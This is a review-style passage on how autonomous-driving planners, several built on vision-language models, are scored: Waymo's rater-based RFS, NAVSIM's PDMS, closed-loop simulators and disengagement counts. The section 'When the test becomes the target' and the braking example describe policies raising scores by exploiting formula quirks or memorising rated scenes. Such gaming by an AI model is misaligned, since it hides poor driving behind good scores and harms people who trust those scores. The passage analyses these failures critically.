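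The usual distance measure is average distance error (ADE), the mean gap between a plan and one reference path. Across 19 models submitted to Waymo, a better ADE was only loosely associated with a better RFS. The reference path is not always the recorded drive. *FROST-Drive* (2026) instead uses the path that raters liked best. In *GGDriver*'s comparison (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), FROST-Drive had a higher RFS than AutoVLA (7.86 against 7.56) despite a larger ADE over five seconds (3.57 metres against 2.96). A plan can be far from the reference path but match a well-rated alternative, or be close to it but fall outside a tight tolerance.

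### Training on the ratings

A score that a program can calculate for any plan can also serve as a reward. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used the RFS this way to win first place in Waymo's 2025 challenge. The team started with a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters and trained it to predict paths from 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. A larger model wrote captions that explained the recorded driving. The team then ran reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compares several plans for the same scene, with the RFS as the main reward. This stage needed only the 479 rated validation scenes and took 12 hours on four processors.

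Two other entries also used Qwen2.5 models. *HMVLM* (2025) describes a model that works through the scene and the driving decision before it plans a path, and that was trained without reinforcement learning. AutoVLA's team used reinforcement learning but rewarded the model for a low ADE.

| Model | Driving data besides Waymo's | Reward in reinforcement learning | Test RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Ordinary driving in Japan | RFS | 7.99 |
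| HMVLM | None | No reinforcement learning | 7.74 |
| AutoVLA | Two other driving datasets | Low ADE | 7.56 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the test, and they call the reward the major reason Poutine gained more from this training than AutoVLA did. That is plausible, but the table can't establish it because the models also differ in their data, captions and prompts. Poutine was also well ahead before any reinforcement learning, with a score of 7.91, so training on the RFS added about 0.08 of its 0.43-point lead over AutoVLA. On the validation scenes, leaving out either the Japanese driving data or the captions lowered Poutine's score by 0.17 to 0.18 points, about twice the gain from training on the RFS.

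Two later studies also count against a simple explanation. *NORD* (Rawal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used RFS as the reward for a model with the same 3-billion-parameter backbone as Poutine. With far less data and no written reasoning, the model scored 7.71, slightly below HMVLM. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) retrained several models on Waymo's data alone and used RFS as the reward for all of them. On 100 scenes kept out of the reinforcement learning, AutoVLA gained only 0.04 points, while ReCogDrive gained 0.32. A clean test of the reward would run reinforcement learning twice from the same trained model, once with each reward.

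Lu and colleagues suggest that training depends heavily on which plans a model proposes. If all its plans for a scene follow the same manoeuvre, their scores are nearly equal and GRPO gives the model little to learn from. When the team drew 128 plans per scene from each of four ordinary models and kept the best, the average was still below 8.13, the score of the recorded drives. Their method, DIAL, generates plans under eight intents, such as turning left, changing lanes or slowing down. With 128 plans spread over these intents, the best averaged 9.14. Reinforcement learning on 16 plans per scene, two for each intent, then raised the score of the single plan the model chose from about 7.7 to 8.2 on the 100 held-out scenes. Versions that drew all their plans from one intent peaked lower and then got worse.

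### The best scores so far

Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, report the highest published test score, 8.135. Their model, Alpamayo 1.5, writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They left the model unchanged and used 120 of the rated validation scenes to train a small controller that sets how strongly the reasoning influences each of the ten steps that produce the path.

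Sun and colleagues' planner scores nearly as high, at 8.110. It proposes 64 paths and picks one after processing in detail the parts of the camera images that each path crosses. They describe it as pure imitation learning, but they trained the path selector to predict the RFS. Both leading systems therefore learned from the ratings, but neither used reinforcement learning to change how its planner generates paths.

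These scores are about as high as the 8.13 that Rowe and colleagues report for the recorded drives, but the comparison is rough because the 8.13 comes from the validation scenes and the models' scores come from the test scenes. The two leading models differ by only 0.025 points. If every test scene counted equally, raising about six of the 1,505 scenes from 4 to 10 would close that gap.

### When the test becomes the target

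Training on the RFS makes it less useful as a test, because a policy can raise its score by driving better or by learning the quirks of the formula, and we can't distinguish the two from the score alone.

Keeping the test ratings secret partly addresses this problem. Waymo allows only six test submissions every 30 days, so teams can't easily work out the ratings by trial and error. Poutine's score rose from 7.91 to 7.99 on scenes whose ratings it had never used, so the gain can't come from memorizing those ratings.

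Memorization is a risk with so few rated scenes. Lu and colleagues trained on 338 scenes and held back 100. DIAL gained 1.26 points on all 438 scenes but only 0.52 on the held-out ones. A model called Curious-VLA gained 1.33 and 0.15, so nearly all its improvement was on scenes it had trained on. Even the held-out gains are slightly overstated, because the team used the same 100 scenes to choose which checkpoint to report.

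Keeping the ratings secret doesn't stop a policy from exploiting weaknesses in the RFS formula, because the formula is the same for every scene. Lu and colleagues identify two such weaknesses. The RFS checks a plan only at three and five seconds, so the path between those times can vary without affecting the score. It also uses the best match among the three rated paths, so a policy can specialize in whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy.

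Their training reward therefore checks the plan at every second from one to five. It also replaces the best match with a weighted average over the rated paths,

reward at one moment = Σ wₚ yₚ dₚ, with wₚ = exp(τyₚ) / Σ exp(τy_q),

where yₚ is the rating of path p, and dₚ is 1 within the tolerance and shrinks outside it. Here τ sets how strongly the weights favour the best-rated path. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the policy can't change them by changing its plan.

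This training reward is harder to exploit, but it can score a plan very low even if raters considered it good. Suppose the ratings are 10, 8 and 4, the three paths are far apart and τ is 1. A plan that matches the best path earns about 8.8, while one that matches the path rated 8 earns only about 1, compared with 8 under the ordinary RFS. The team still reports results with the ordinary RFS.

The RFS measures how close a plan is to three paths that people rated earlier. Because people did not rate the policy's own plans, training on the RFS may not teach the policy to drive the way they want. Showing raters new plans from the trained policy, mixed with plans from the policy before training, would test directly whether people prefer the trained policy's driving. It would also identify good new plans that the RFS formula scores at 4.

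### Scores from written rules

NAVSIM, another widely used test, needs no raters. It takes a four-second plan, simulates the car following it and calculates the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision and C for comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

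Because NC multiplies everything else, a plan with an NC of zero scores 0, however far the car gets. A car that stays parked in a scene where it could drive gets nothing for progress but full marks for the rest, so it scores 7/12, or 58 points. NAVSIM therefore ranks a crash below staying parked, unlike most of the hand-written rewards that Knox and colleagues checked. But the average score is still lenient on crashes. The recorded human drives score 94.8, so a planner that drives that well in 62% of the scenes where it could drive and crashes in the other 38% averages about the same as one that never moves.

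Xu and colleagues point out that the rules need exact positions for everything the car might hit, which are hard to provide for a flock of birds. The rules also penalize leaving the road to avoid a crash, while a human rater can see that this was the right choice. However, written rules take almost no effort to apply and give the same plan the same score every time.

Programs can also use the rules to produce training labels. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* starts with a planner that proposes 256 paths for each scene. The method keeps the quarter closest to the recorded human drive and computes a reward for each as a weighted sum of the logarithms of its scores. Paths with rewards above −0.6 count as desirable and those below −1.0 as undesirable. A path with an NC of 0.01 loses 2.3 points on that term alone, so it cannot count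 as desirable even with a perfect progress score. KTO, which learns from individual paths labelled good or bad, then trains the planner on these labels.

KTO and direct training on the rewards together raised the planner's PDMS from 88.3 to 89.6. The paper doesn't test the extra training without KTO, so KTO's share of the gain is unknown. The "preferences" come from rules and a recorded drive, and nobody compared or rated the paths.

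Rawal and colleagues found that the learning algorithm can matter more than the reward. With the PDMS as the main reward, ordinary GRPO, which divides each plan's advantage by the spread of scores in its group, raised their model's score only from 76.7 to 77.2. Without that division, the model reached 85.6. The division makes an easy scene where half the plans score 0.9 and half score 1 count as much as a hard scene where half score 0 and half score 1. Without it, the hard scene counts ten times as much.

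Planners have since caught up with the recorded human drives on this test. *WTR-Drive* (2026) reports 94.66, and *DriveZero* (2026) reports the first camera-to-path model to beat the human score of 94.8. That doesn't make the model a better driver than a person, because the human drives lose points almost entirely on progress, where they get 87.5, and have perfect scores for collisions and for staying on the drivable area. A related policy in *DriveZero*, which receives exact positions instead of images, reaches 95.8 by raising progress to 91.5, but its collision score is slightly below the human one.

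### Why a good plan doesn't make a good drive

A car on the road follows only the first part of each plan before making a new one. A planner can therefore drive badly even if each of its plans is good.

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h and the best-rated path starts braking at once, at 2 m/s². The planner's path brakes just as hard but starts half a second later. It is 2.75 metres ahead of the best-rated path after three seconds and 4.75 metres ahead after five, both within the tolerances, so it gets the full 10 points. If the planner makes a new plan every half second and puts off braking by another half second each time, the car never brakes.

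The starting point also makes the test easier. Waymo's labellers choose a moment when the recorded car has already begun to respond to a hazard, and the policy receives the car's recent speed and acceleration. A policy may therefore learn to continue existing braking without detecting the hazard, whereas on the road it has to start braking by itself.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists more general reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. Open-loop tests can't reveal drift, and the other road users in them usually don't react to the plan. Closed-loop results depend on chance and on details of the simulator and of the program that turns a path into steering.

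Seo and Joa give an example of the disagreement from a simulator built from real drives. Removing the model's written reasoning lowered the distance cost of its plans by 3%. But when the car drove for ten seconds, it passed 243 of 300 scenes without the reasoning, compared with 252 with it, and at-fault collisions rose from 13 to 21. Their controller did better on both tests and passed 262 scenes. Each version drove each scene only once, so luck may account for part of these differences.

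Some open-loop scores are still informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the results of eight methods on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The PDMS had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score, while distance errors had no significant correlation with it. Progress was the best single predictor, at 0.83. The collision term reached only 0.45, partly because nearly all the methods scored close to 100 on it. Some methods ranked differently on the two tests, and eight methods are too few to establish how strong the relation is.

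### What simulators can show

In a closed-loop simulator, a planner that keeps putting off its braking will eventually hit something. The simulators differ in what else they test.

CARLA gives the policy camera images, so both vision failures and bad decisions can lower its score. *AgentMoT* (2026) reports a driving score of 94.48 on Bench2Drive, with success on 85% of the 220 routes. The same system scores 92.33 on a newer version of the benchmark, so comparisons between papers need to account for the version. The planner that Sun and colleagues built ranks near the top on both Waymo's test and NAVSIM, but its driving score on Bench2Drive is 72.18. They trained it separately for each benchmark, and *AgentMoT*'s training data may differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the difference between open-loop and closed-loop skill.

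MetaDrive generates random road layouts, which makes it suitable for testing whether a policy can drive on roads it wasn't trained on. Highway-env is even simpler, representing vehicles as rectangles on a flat road. By default, its other cars follow the same two traffic models that Huang and colleagues used as a fallback driver. It runs fast enough to compare many learning methods, but a policy that does well there has only learned to handle cars that follow those two models, which doesn't show that it can handle a distracted driver or a child behind a parked van.

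These tests don't involve passengers unless researchers add them. A car can finish every route without a collision and still brake in a way that frightens people. Closed-loop success and human ratings therefore measure different things, and a policy needs to do well on both.

### Distance between takeovers

Tests on public roads include real traffic, weather and sensors. Companies and journalists have most often quoted the distance per disengagement, which is the average distance test cars drive between times when the automated system hands over control or a safety driver takes it. This figure became well known because California for years required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements annually.

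Distance per disengagement depends heavily on where a company drives. If its cars need one takeover per 2,000 km on motorways and one per 200 km in cities, moving its tests from cities to motorways makes the same policy look ten times better. The figure also depends on the safety drivers. A driver who takes over at every doubtful moment makes the test safer but lowers the figure, while one who waits to see whether the car will recover raises it. This makes the figure a poor way to compare companies. It would be even worse as a training reward, because a policy could improve it by avoiding difficult streets.

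Crashes are a more meaningful outcome, but they are rare. To be 95% confident that a policy crashes less than once per 100,000 km, a team would need about 300,000 km without a crash. If the team then retrains the policy, those kilometres may no longer count. Waymo's rare scenes partly avoid this problem by concentrating on dangerous moments, but the whole test set contains only about two hours of planned driving, which no car has carried out.
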